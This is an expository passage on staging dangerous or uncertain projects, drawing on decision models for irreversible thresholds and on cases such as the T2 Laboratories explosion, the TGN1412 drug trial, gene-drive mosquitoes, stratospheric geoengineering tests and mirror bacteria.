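T2 could have used a cheaper stage, a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a process and asks what would happen if each part went wrong. One of T2's design consultants had said the company needed one. The Board found no evidence that T2 did the study, and thinks a thorough one would probably have led to the right laboratory tests.

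### Forty-four pioneer plants

Few new plants explode, but many cost far more or produce far less than planned. To find out why, Merrow and colleagues collected over 400 pieces of information on each of 44 process plants in the United States and Canada, from 34 companies. The companies chose the plants, but the researchers asked them to favour plants with some new technology and not to pick one just because it had gone badly. The researchers then applied regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each of several factors, to 106 cost estimates and to the output of 43 plants.

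The earliest estimates averaged 49 percent of what the plants finally cost. The estimates companies used to decide whether to pay for a full engineering design averaged 78 percent. Companies tended to blame inflation, new regulations, strikes and changes of plan, but together these explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. Most of the rest was associated with new technology, trouble with impurities, the number of linked steps, and how little the company knew about its project and site when it made the estimate.

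Suppose a company prices a six-step plant while the process is still in the laboratory. Half the cost is in new technology, impurities are a serious problem, and the engineers have only assumptions about the site. The regression predicts that the company's estimate will be about 41 percent of the true cost. If the company waits until it has tested the process at close to commercial scale and finished the design for a real site, the predicted estimate rises to 78 percent of the true cost.

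An error of this size matters because the Roberts–Weitzman rule depends on an accurate expected cost. With a σ of 20, doubling the expected cost from 10 to 20 raises the cutoff from −10.4 to about +6. Early cost estimates for new plants are nearly always too low.

Companies usually assume that a plant will produce 85 to 95 percent of its design capacity, but 22 of the 43 plants produced less than 85 percent in the second six months after start-up. Four factors accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in output between plants.

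| Factor | Change in output, in percentage points of design capacity |
|---|---|
| Each step that is new to commercial use | −9.7 |
| Each 10 percent of the heat and material balances taken from earlier plants | +3.3 |
| Each point of difficulty with waste during development, on a scale of 0 to 5 | −4.1 |
| The plant handles mainly solids | −17.9 |

The heat and material balances are equations for the energy and substances that flow in and out of every step, and engineers use them to size the equipment. Without data from an earlier plant, they must calculate the flows from theory or guess. A plant with two new steps, half its balances based on earlier plants and a waste score of 2 would be expected to reach 75 percent of capacity if it handled liquids or gases, and 57 percent if it handled solids, as coal plants do. Low output is very expensive. In an example for shale oil, a plant running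 at 85 percent of capacity could sell its oil for less than $40 a barrel, but at 50 percent it would need more than $60.

There are good reasons to doubt the precise figures. The researchers chose these factors from a long list and tested the formula on the same plants they had used to build it, which makes almost any formula look better than it is. Company engineers also scored the difficulties with impurities and waste, and some probably remembered more trouble at plants that later worked badly. The number of new steps is harder to misremember. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent of capacity, compared with 66 percent for the others.

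Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between a company's pilot facilities and either cost growth or output, but data were missing for many plants. They also argue that success in a small pilot doesn't make a technology "known", and that a demonstration should use equipment of the same size as the commercial plant. That conclusion partly reflects their definitions, since they counted every step as new until someone had used it commercially. In their cost formula, poor project definition did less harm once a process had left the research stage, which companies often do by running a large pilot. So pilots probably improve cost estimates, but it is unclear whether they improve output.

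The practical advice fits the theory of staging well. A company should introduce new steps one at a time if they don't depend on each other, and should wait for its first plant to run before designing the next. Finishing the design of a pioneer plant removes much of the doubt about cost, but the doubt about output remains until the plant works. This is another reason to think the American government would have learned more by building its synthetic fuel plants in sequence than all at once.

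### Measuring the hazard without building the plant

The sealed cell in the T2 investigation is a calorimeter, an instrument that measures heat. Another type, the reaction calorimeter, holds one or two litres, about the same as T2's flask, so T2's vessel was big enough for this kind of measurement. As ESCIS explains, liquid flows through a jacket around the vessel and keeps the mixture at a chosen temperature. The temperature difference between the jacket and the mixture shows how fast the reaction is giving off heat. Adding up the heat over the whole run gives the total, which is used to calculate the adiabatic temperature rise.

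The results can change the design of a process while changes are still cheap. Suppose a mixture runs at 100 °C, would warm by 150 K if all of it reacted without cooling, and decomposes quickly above 230 °C. If the operator puts everything in at the start, a cooling failure could take the mixture to 250 °C. If the operator instead adds one ingredient slowly enough that no more than 20 percent of its total amount is ever in the reactor unreacted, a failure would add only 30 K, provided that the feed stops at once. The calorimeter shows how much unreacted material has built up at each point, and so when a failure would be worst.

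Adiabatic calorimeters, such as the sealed cell, let the mixture heat itself. Their main weakness is that the cell absorbs some of the heat. Process Industry Informer notes that this share is very low in a large vessel, where the contents far outweigh the metal. It can be considerable in a small one. If the cell absorbs a third of the heat in the example above, the mixture warms by 100 K instead of 150 and stops at 200 °C. An analyst can correct for the cell by multiplying the measured rise by 1.5, but the result still omits the heat from the decomposition above 230 °C, which never started in the test.

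People also misread these tests. Laboratories often report an "onset" temperature at which a substance begins to give off heat, but the substance can be dangerous below it. ESCIS points out that the reported onset depends on how sensitive the instrument is and how fast it heats the sample. Suppose an instrument detects heat only at 10 watts per kilogram, while a large unstirred store would slowly overheat at 0.1 watts per kilogram. If the reaction doubles in speed every 10 K, the store becomes dangerous about 66 K below the reported onset.

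Once engineers have measured the heat and how it varies with temperature, they can calculate what a cooling failure would do in a vessel of any size. The calculation covers only the reactions they know about. It also needs good figures for mixing and heat transfer in equipment that may not exist yet, and the RAND results suggest how uncertain such figures can be. Other things equal, a plant whose balances all came from earlier plants produced 33 percentage points more of its capacity than a plant with no balances from earlier plants. The plants RAND studied date from the 1960s and 1970s. Design software has improved since, but it still can't account for a reaction that nobody has measured.

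Testing the chemicals also cannot reveal every fault in the equipment. ESCIS doubts that any risk analysis would have predicted the accident with the raised stirrer, which resulted from a series of small modifications. It recommends designs that limit the damage whatever the cause. The steam in that plant could reach 150 °C, although the process needed only 110 °C. Limiting the steam to 110 °C would have kept the heating system from contributing to the runaway, even if nobody had thought about the stirrer.

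## When running a stage can itself cause irreversible harm

Every batch at T2 Laboratories gave the owners information about the process but also put the plant at risk. The staging models so far mostly leave out that kind of risk, because in them a funder who gets bad news usually loses only money. In a footnote to the Pandora's box paper, Weitzman notes that 1 − β, instead of representing the discount for delay, can be the probability that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident that wipes out all rewards and ends the search. Pandora's rule still holds, but the reservation prices change.

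### A reservation price that allows for accidents

Suppose opening a box costs c and causes an accident with probability q. The accident ends the search and does further damage L. Without an accident, the box contains R with probability p and otherwise nothing. Ignoring interest, a searcher who already has a reward z and opens the box can expect

−c − qL + (1 − q)[z + p(R − z)].

The reservation price is the z that equals this expression:

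z = [(1 − q)pR − c − qL] / [(1 − q)p + q].

If q is zero, this reduces to R − c/p, as before. The term qL adds to the fee. The denominator includes q because an accident also destroys whatever the searcher had already found, so a searcher with a good reward in hand has more to lose.

Omega, the riskier of Weitzman's two technologies, costs 20 and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240.

| Chance of an accident | Further damage | Omega's reservation price |
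|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 140 |
| 5% | 0 | 107 |
| 5% | 200 | 65 |
| 5% | 500 | 2.5 |

With damage of 200, omega falls behind alpha, whose reservation price is 70. The department should develop alpha first and try omega only if alpha yields its lower saving, 55. If the damage is more than 512, omega isn't worth trying even if the department has no alternative. A company whose accidents hurt only its neighbours might leave L out and use a reservation price of 107 for omega, when the right figure for the company and its neighbours together is 2.5.

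The same reasoning applies to the order of compulsory stages within a single project. Suppose a project must pass two tests that cost 5 each, and each has an even chance of ending it. One is harmless, and the other has a 2 percent chance of doing damage worth 500, which raises its expected cost to 15. Running the harmless test first costs 5 + ½(15) = 12.5 on average. The reverse order costs 15 + ½(5) = 17.5, because the funder then runs the dangerous test on projects that the harmless one would have stopped.

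### Gain per unit of risk

Weitzman also showed that the older gold-mining problem is a special case of Pandora's problem. A miner has one digging machine and several mines. Mine i holds Gᵢ of gold, and after digging it out the machine breaks down permanently with probability qᵢ. The miner keeps the gold already dug, so a breakdown forfeits only the gold in the remaining mines. The best plan is to dig the mines in decreasing order of Gᵢ/qᵢ, the gain per unit of breakdown risk.

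We can check this by comparing two mines. Digging mine 1 first yields G₁ + (1 − q₁)G₂ on average, and digging mine 2 first yields G₂ + (1 − q₂)G₁. The first is larger if G₁/q₁ is larger than G₂/q₂. For example, if mine 1 has 100 of gold and a 50 percent breakdown risk, its ratio is 200. If mine 2 has 30 of gold and a 10 percent risk, its ratio is 300. Starting with mine 2 yields 120 on average, while starting with mine 1 yields 115.

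If a breakdown also does damage L, each mine's index becomes G/q − L. Every index falls by the same amount, so the order doesn't change, but the miner should now skip any mine whose G/q is below L. With damage of 250, only the smaller mine is still worth digging.

### When small steps help

People often recommend small steps for dangerous projects. Whether they help depends on what a step reveals before it does harm.

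Suppose a technology becomes disastrous beyond some scale between 0 and 1, and every point in that range is equally likely to be the threshold. Going straight to 0.6 crosses the threshold with probability 0.6. Going there in six steps of 0.1 gives a chance of survival of

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.4,

so the probability of disaster is still 0.6. The steps divide the risk into six parts without removing any of it.

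A record of safe steps doesn't make the next one safer. If the threshold for disaster is equally likely to lie at any of ten steps, the first step has a one in ten chance of disaster. After five safe steps, the sixth has a one in five chance, because only five possible places remain. The risk can rise even if there may be no threshold at all. If the chance of no threshold is 50 percent at the start, five safe steps raise it to two in three, yet the risk of the next step also rises, from 5 percent to 6.7 percent.

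Suppose that when the next step would cross the threshold, the step before it gives a warning 80 percent of the time, and the funder then stops. The first step has no warning before it, so its risk is still 0.1. The other five steps have a combined risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which lowers the total to 0.20. Half of the remaining risk comes from the first step, which is a good reason to make that step especially small.

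The steps must also be no longer than the distance at which warnings work. If warnings detect only thresholds up to 0.1 ahead, two steps of 0.3 carry a 0.52 chance of disaster. The funder must also act on the warnings. One who acts on only half of them faces a 0.40 chance of disaster even with six steps. T2, for example, carried on after unexpected heat in three of its first ten batches.

Small steps can help without warnings if the harm is reversible. They don't make crossing the threshold less likely, but a funder who crosses it on a step of 0.1 knows where it is to within 0.1, while one who crosses it in a single jump to 0.6 knows only that it is below 0.6. The first funder can repair the damage and then stay just below the threshold. Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, study a manager who chooses a pollution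 level each period and can reverse the damage at a cost. How much the manager should experiment depends on that cost, what is already known about the threshold, and the discount rate.

A small step may also reveal other things, such as whether the product sells. Getting that kind of information is the usual reason for staging, and the funder has to weigh its value against the danger of the step.

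### When to stop for good

Environmental economists have studied irreversible thresholds since the 1970s. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, consider an aquifer that salt water will ruin if the groundwater falls below some unknown level. Every level already reached is safe, so the manager can hold the groundwater where it is by pumping only as much as flows in, or pump more and risk ruining the aquifer.

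Lowering the water a little further is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the chance of hitting the threshold multiplied by the value of the income that would be lost forever. The manager should therefore stop for good at any level within a certain range, even though going further would be profitable if the threshold were known to be lower.

In Tsur and Zemel's worked example, a manager with no threshold to worry about would lower a full aquifer by 1 unit. When the threshold's location is uncertain, each further hundredth of a unit carries about a 2 percent risk of crossing it, and the manager should stop at 0.59. A manager who takes over an aquifer already 0.8 units down should neither lower it further nor let it refill, because 0.8 has proved safe. The best policy therefore depends on how far earlier managers lowered the aquifer. In related work on endangered species, Tsur and Zemel find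 that the range of stopping points depends on the immediate risk of extinction and the penalty for it.

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) examines whether to increase use of a resource in one step or many. If crossing the threshold destroys the resource completely, reaching a given level of use is equally risky either way, and one step brings the benefits sooner. The user should therefore experiment once, at the start, or never. The table applies Diekert's formula to a user whose satisfaction rises with the square root of use, who discounts future satisfaction by 5 percent a period, and who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

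| Level already proved safe | Best single increase | Chance that it destroys the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.345 or more | 0 | 0 |

The more a user can already enjoy safely, the less it makes sense to risk. The large gamble in the first row is reasonable only because that user has no safe benefit to lose, and ruin in this model means going back to nothing. The same reasoning does not apply to a technology that could harm people who are doing well without it.

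Several users acting separately will usually take larger risks, since each gets the whole gain from using more but bears only part of the risk. With ten users, the first increase in the table would be 0.51 instead of 0.35 in the cautious outcome, but if each user expects the others to take everything, they will all try to do the same.

Gradual steps make sense again if a larger overshoot does more damage than a small one. Diekert finds that this effect must be strong enough to outweigh the losses from delay, and that patient users take smaller first steps. A funder who wants to justify a gradual approach should therefore be able to identify a warning, a way to repair the damage, or a reason a small overshoot would be less harmful than a large one.

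### Harm that arrives late

The cases so far assume that crossing the threshold has immediate effects, so a completed step is known to be safe. But the damage often takes years to appear. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare this to skating on thin ice. The ice cracks some time before it breaks, so a skater who turns back before the break is closer to the shore when it happens. In their model the skater can't hear the crack, which means the decision maker doesn't know the threshold has been crossed until the damage appears.

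They define the legacy of the past as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. Suppose a funder jumps to 0.6 in the example above, and the catastrophe follows a crossing after a random delay that averages ten years. After t quiet years, the legacy is

0.6e^(−t/10) / (0.4 + 0.6e^(−t/10)).

If no disaster has appeared, the probability that one is still coming falls from 60 percent at the start to 36 percent after ten years, 17 percent after twenty and 7 percent after thirty. If the funder instead takes six steps a year apart, only about a quarter of the disasters triggered by the first five will have appeared by the sixth. A review held that soon would usually find no disaster, whether or not the project was safe.

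What to do about a large legacy depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the level at which a planner should stop if nothing has been triggered with the best level if a catastrophe is certainly coming.

If the second level is lower, because a catastrophe does much more harm at a high level, the planner should reduce the level when the legacy is large. As quiet years pass, the legacy shrinks and the planner can raise the level again. In a simulated epidemic where too many infections might cause the health system to collapse, a planner who prioritizes saving lives begins with a complete lockdown, then gradually relaxes it until infections return to their starting level. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final level of infections.

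If the second level is higher, retreating does little good, and the advice becomes fatalistic. The planner should go further when the legacy is larger, to enjoy the benefits while they last. At the point where the planner stops, the gain from going slightly further equals

a/(a + r) × [(1 − π)hD + πD′],

where π is the legacy, h is the rate at which further steps trigger a catastrophe, D is the damage, and D′ is how fast the damage grows with the level. The fraction in front discounts for delay, with a as the yearly chance that a triggered catastrophe arrives and r as the interest rate. A larger π puts more weight on D′, which is the smaller term in this case, so the planner stops later. In a simple model of carbon emissions, Liski and Salanié find that above a critical legacy the best plan is to emit without limit, which is certain to cause the catastrophe.

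That advice depends on the claim that retreat is useless. Someone who wants to continue a dangerous project has a motive to make that claim, and also to exaggerate the probability that the damage is already done. Diekert's model also makes retreat useless, because crossing the threshold destroys everything even if the user then pulls back. Even with delay, the user should experiment at most once.

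### Declining to experiment

Some situations offer no safe way to learn. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a program that faces a series of cases and must act or abstain in each. Abstaining earns nothing and reveals nothing, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The program is given one familiar case in which acting earns a positive reward, and is told that the reward changes by at most a fixed amount k per unit of distance from that case.

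Many standard learning methods begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar cases are common enough, a program that always acts on its first case can have an infinite expected loss compared with the best policy. Suppose the chance that a case is more than d units from the familiar one is 1/d, for any d above 1. Cases between 1 and 10 units away then add 2.3 to the average distance. Cases between 10 and 100 units away are rarer but also add 2.3, as does each further tenfold range. The average distance is therefore infinite, and so is the average harm if harm grows in proportion to distance.

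Even a cautious program can't always guarantee a small average loss per case. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, all 1,000 units from the familiar one, and k is 1. Acting might always earn 1, or it might always lose 999. A program that never acts forgoes a total of 1,000 in the first situation, and a program that acts even once loses at least 999 in the second. In an extreme version, which Liaw and Plaut call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad, and the program can only guess between them because nothing tells them apart.

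Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut propose a method that acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case and stops acting where the evidence already shows harm. The region is larger when the program has more cases ahead. If the cases come from a fixed distribution, the method's average loss per case compared with the best policy approaches zero, but this guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features describing each case grows.

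The method assumes that harm increases gradually with distance. T2's second reaction began only about 6 degrees above its hottest laboratory batch, and a true threshold has no gradual decline before it to learn from. The method and small steps both help when a danger produces small effects before large ones.

### A budget for harm

Software companies release updates in stages, first to a small share of users and then to more. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives a rule for choosing the size of each stage. The company sets a budget for the total harm the release may do, and a maximum probability of exceeding it. At each stage, it gives the update to as many users as these limits allow, up to half of them. If the budget runs out, nobody else gets the update.

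The company can divide the permitted risk among the stages. If the chance of exceeding the budget in stage t, given that it has lasted until then, is at most Δₜ, the overall chance is at most

1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T).

To keep it below 5 percent over five equal stages, each stage can have a risk of about 1 percent.

Suppose the budget is $1,000, and the company estimates the update's average effect per user at zero, with a standard deviation of $1. Ignoring differences between users, a 1 percent risk of exceeding the budget allows about 430 users in the first stage. If the results leave the estimate at zero but cut the standard deviation to 10 cents, the company can expand to about 4,300 users in total. It can expand because it is less uncertain about the effect, whereas a fixed timetable would expand the release whatever the results.

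This works because harm from a software update is roughly proportional to the number of people who have it, and the company can measure that harm between stages. Li and colleagues also assume that one user's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. An organism that reproduces after a small release breaks the first two conditions and probably the third. The rule also limits only how often losses exceed the budget, not by how much, so a 5 percent chance of losing $1,001 and a 5 percent chance of losing $1 billion are equally acceptable under it.

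### Does expected value suit unlimited losses?

The accident-adjusted reservation price uses expected value, so if L is infinite, any stage with the slightest chance of an accident has a price of minus infinity. A one-in-a-billion risk therefore gets the same price as a one-in-ten risk. Liaw and Plaut's result has the same feature, because a program that acts indiscriminately on its first case only 1 percent of the time can also have an infinite expected loss. If doing nothing also carries a tiny risk of infinite loss, expected value provides no basis for choosing.

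One reply is that real losses are finite, however large. That rescues the arithmetic but makes it very sensitive to q. Omega is worth trying on its own only if

q < 28 / (48 + L).

q can be as high as 5 percent if L is 500, but it must be below about one in 36,000 if L is a million. It would take about 107,000 trials without an accident to show, from trials alone and with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is that low. So for very large losses, the decision has to rest on knowledge of how the accident could happen, because running enough safe stages to demonstrate the risk is impractical.

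Repetition raises another objection. Suppose a funder can repeatedly stake everything on a bet that has a 99 percent chance of adding 10 percent to its wealth and a 1 percent chance of wiping it out. Each bet raises expected wealth by 8.9 percent, so a funder that maximises expected wealth should always take the next one. After 100 bets, expected wealth is about 5,000 times its starting level, but there is a 63 percent chance that nothing is left. The high average comes entirely from the other 37 percent of cases, in which the funder wins every bet and becomes enormously rich.

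A defender of expected value can answer that the funder should maximise something other than wealth, since 5,000 times as much money is not 5,000 times as useful. That is a fair answer for money, but it helps less when the loss is a population or an ecosystem, because people disagree about how much benefit elsewhere would make up for it, or whether any could. Averaging over many projects works when gains from some can offset losses from others, but an accident that ends all the projects leaves no gains to offset the loss.

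A cap on the probability of ruin removes the need to value the loss, but it has to cover all the projects together. If a hundred independent projects each have a 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent. To keep the combined risk below 1 percent, each project's risk would have to be no more than about one in 10,000.

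## How medicine, ecology and climate research stage dangerous experiments

Running enough safe trials to rule out a rare disaster is rarely practical, so researchers doing dangerous experiments look for a first stage that is small enough to be safe but still informative about later stages. New drugs usually have such a stage. One is harder to find for an organism that spreads by itself or a change to the climate, and there may be none for bacteria built from mirror-image molecules.

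### The first dose of a new drug

In a first-in-human trial, researchers give a new drug to a few people at a low dose, then give higher doses to further groups as long as the earlier groups tolerate theirs. Researchers have traditionally set the starting dose by finding the highest dose that does no visible harm to animals, converting it to a human equivalent, and dividing by a safety factor of at least ten.

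TeGenero, a small German company, used this method for TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The drug acts on T cells, which help direct the immune system and normally need two signals to become active. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that TGN1412 could activate them without the usual signal from a foreign substance. According to *TGN1412*, a review of the case, monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks, equivalent to about 16 in people. A tenfold margin would have allowed 1.6, but the company chose 0.1.

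On 13 March 2006 eight men entered the trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two a placebo, about ten minutes apart. Symptoms began within about 90 minutes of each infusion, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. All six men given the drug had a cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases large amounts of signalling molecules into the body. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* records that all six also had multiorgan failure. They survived, but the Royal Statistical Society (2007) describes the consequences as severe and in some cases long-term.

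The monkeys had not reacted because their T cells differ from ours. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses, attributes the disaster to differences in where the drug's target, a receptor called CD28, appears on those cells. *Living in LALA land?* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to different receptors. The safety factor of 500 gave little protection because the monkeys hadn't shown the reaction at any dose.

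A better measure of the first dose is the share of receptors it fills, which is

C / (C + K),

where C is the drug's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration that fills half of them. In a 70-kilogram man with 2.5 litres of plasma, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram gives a C of about 19 nanomoles per litre. K is about 1.9, so the first dose filled about 91 percent of the receptors. The later groups were due to receive 0.5, 2 and 5 milligrams per kilogram, which would have filled 98 percent or more. The starting dose was only a fiftieth of the highest planned dose, but it would have had most of the effect.

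An expert group led by immunologist Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports that one was to give the first dose to only one person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop. With that precaution, the London trial would probably have injured one man instead of six. A European guideline followed in 2007. For powerful immune drugs, researchers now aim to start near the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, which they estimate partly from tests on human cells. *Immunocytokines in cancer* recommends this as the main method, with animal results as a supplement.

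A starting dose of TGN1412 that filled 10 percent of the receptors would have been about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, roughly a ninetieth of the dose TeGenero started with in London. Another company later restarted testing at 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram and worked up to 0.007, which fills about 40 percent of the receptors by the same formula. Volunteers tolerated these doses, and the drug had measurable effects on their immune cells. TeGenero could therefore have run a safe and informative first stage at much lower doses.

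Dosing one person first works best when the harm is quick and common. If one person in ten would react, the first volunteer has a 90 percent chance of being fine. Harm can also build up over repeated doses. In France in 2016, a volunteer died after several daily doses of the drug BIA 10-2474, although dozens of people had already taken smaller amounts without serious harm. According to the conference report *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, that death led to a revised European guideline, in force since February 2018.

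### Releasing a gene that spreads

A gene normally has a 50 percent chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that raises that chance, to more than 90 percent in the case GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) describes. It can therefore spread a trait through a wild population even if the trait doesn't help the animals that carry it. The main target is malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. A drive could stop mosquitoes from carrying the parasite or make the mosquito population collapse.

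The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) recommends five phases: preparation, laboratory work, field research, staged release into the environment, and surveillance afterwards. Researchers can return to an earlier phase when they find something unexpected. The World Health Organization's 2014 framework for modified mosquitoes similarly goes from the laboratory to large cages or isolated sites, then to staged open releases and long-term monitoring.

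Cage experiments are a good early stage for answering some questions about gene drives. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London used a gene drive to eliminate caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations. Such tests show whether a drive spreads and whether the insects evolve resistance to it, but they can't show what happens to a wetland when one of its mosquito species disappears.

The difficulty comes with the first open release. Suppose a mosquito with one copy of the drive passes it to 95 percent of its offspring, and the drive has no effect on survival. If q is the drive's share of all copies of the gene, its share in the next generation will be

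q² + 1.9q(1 − q).

If a release brings q to 1 percent, q reaches 37 percent after six generations and 99 percent after ten. A release a hundred times smaller takes only about seven more generations to reach the same level. Real drives spread more slowly if they weaken the insects, and a drive may die out by chance after a very small release. But if the drive takes hold, releasing fewer mosquitoes mostly delays the outcome, so the first open release may commit everyone in the species' range to the full project.

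The National Academies warned that gene drives fit badly into regulation based on confinement and that the changes they cause may be irreversible. A second drive, which would itself spread once released, could in principle overwrite the first, but *Gene Drive Briefing Slides* (2017) advises against relying on that as the only safeguard.

Self-limiting designs make a small trial stage possible again. The simplest have no drive. One version is a gene that kills the daughters of released males but lets the sons live. Its share of the population roughly halves each generation, so after ten generations less than 0.1 percent of the original share is left. A "daisy-chain" drive has several parts, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it dies out and the rest eventually follow. Other designs spread only if they exceed a certain share of the population, so a few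 insects that stray into the next valley won't spread the design there. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a pioneer of CRISPR-based drives, now leads work on designs that stay local.

With these designs, the harm is roughly in proportion to the number of insects released, just as the harm from a software update is roughly in proportion to the number of devices that receive it. But researchers must release more insects, and they learn less from the test, which shows how modified mosquitoes survive and mate in the wild but not what a drive would do if it kept spreading.

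In 2016 the National Academies concluded that gene-drive organisms were not ready for release, and no country had approved an open release of gene-drive mosquitoes by the end of 2025. Field trials so far have used modified mosquitoes without drives. Burkina Faso hosted a release of sterile males in 2019 and of a second type of mosquito in August 2025, but its government halted the project later that month. Djibouti began releasing self-limiting mosquitoes in 2024, and LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces research there that should inform larger studies. Scientists in Tanzania have built a gene-drive mosquito in the laboratory. The scientist Fredros Okumu argued in Think Global Health in August 2026 that African countries should test the technology themselves. Delay also does harm, because malaria continues to kill people.

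### Reflecting sunlight

Sulphur particles in the stratosphere reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide there and cooled the Earth by roughly half a degree Celsius. Some scientists want to know whether aircraft could cool it in the same way.

Robock and colleagues (2010), in *A Test for Geoengineering?*, argued that nobody can test stratospheric geoengineering without more or less deploying it, partly because of how the particles grow. New sulphur forms small particles in clean air, but if the stratosphere already contains a cloud of particles, much of the sulphur settles on them and makes them larger. Larger particles reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner, so a small release into clean air can't show how well a permanent cloud would work.

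The other reason is that normal variation in the weather makes a small effect hard to detect. Suppose the average global temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and each year is independent. To detect a change, we compare the average temperature over several years with the particles to the average over the same number of years without them, and require a difference of at least two standard errors.

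| Cooling caused by the test | Years needed with the particles |
|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 8 |
| 0.05 °C | 32 |
| 0.01 °C | 800 |

A test half as large must run four times as long. Farmers would most want to know about regional rainfall, which varies much more than global temperature. Robock and colleagues concluded that a test would need to have a large effect for about a decade, which could disrupt food production for many people.

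Advocates of small experiments mostly accept this, but say their experiments address different questions. A Harvard project called SCoPEx planned to release up to about two kilograms of material from a balloon and measure how the particles mixed, grew and reacted with the surrounding air. The direct danger would have been negligible, because two kilograms is less than a seven-billionth of what Pinatubo released. Scientists could put those measurements into climate models and check the models against eruptions. But an eruption is a single pulse, and a model that reproduces one may still be wrong about a cloud that aircraft replenish for decades. Some advocates add that a real programme could start weakly and grow slowly, so that its first years would serve as the test. That is reasonable if the early years are harmless, though the table suggests that they would reveal little about the climate.

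Even small experiments have met strong opposition, largely from people who fear that research will make deployment more likely. SCoPEx cancelled a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous Saami people, objected. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. That June the city council of Alameda, California, stopped an experiment that sprayed sea salt from a ship's deck. In 2025 the British research agency ARIA committed about £57 million to research on climate cooling, including a few small outdoor experiments. One would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a container and bring them back, which would contain the dust almost completely but make the experiment much less realistic. Florida banned climate-cooling interventions the same year. UNU's *Supporting Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board* lists a brief on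 the subject by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, covering both the cooling potential and the "profound" risks.

### Stopping before the first mirror organism

Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed parts and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. In 2019 a workshop for the US National Science Foundation recommended funding early work towards one. In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should make one. The 38 signatories included scientists who had long hoped to make one themselves.

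Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers could enable it to digest ordinary sugar. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

Adamala and colleagues warn that the first such bacterium could escape and survive even if it were made in a secure laboratory and designed to depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. Laboratories have accidents, and bacteria can evolve out of such dependence. Their more important point is that even a perfectly contained strain would not be secure, because removing its safeguards would be fairly easy and other people could copy the method. If a funder got bad news and destroyed the culture, people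 would still know how to make it.

A reassuring result from the first strain would also reveal little about later ones. Esvelt, who raised the alarm among biologists, told Ornes that the first strain might be too fragile to survive outside the lab, but that existing technology could make it tougher. The gain would be small too. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists the production of mirror molecules for medicine as the main potential benefit, and says that chemical synthesis could meet the need.

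Not everyone accepts the danger. Some scientists quoted by Ornes point out that certain carbohydrates already exist in both forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. *Ecological Constraints to Mirror Life* (2026) models competition in the wild and finds that competition from established rivals and a shortage of usable food might severely limit mirror organisms. According to the 2024 warning, such food is plentiful enough in many environments. Measurements could help settle this disagreement. But a microbe that loses the competition for food in soil or seawater could still be harmful inside an animal that can't detect it.

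Researchers can study some of this without making anything alive, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. They disagree about how far to go. Kate Adamala would stop before making a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to an organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules in China, thinks a mirror ribosome could produce useful drugs and is still far from life. George Church, who signed the warning, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that a moratorium is "something that only the good guys are going to sign up for". He would rather track purchases of the ingredients, an option the warning also raised.

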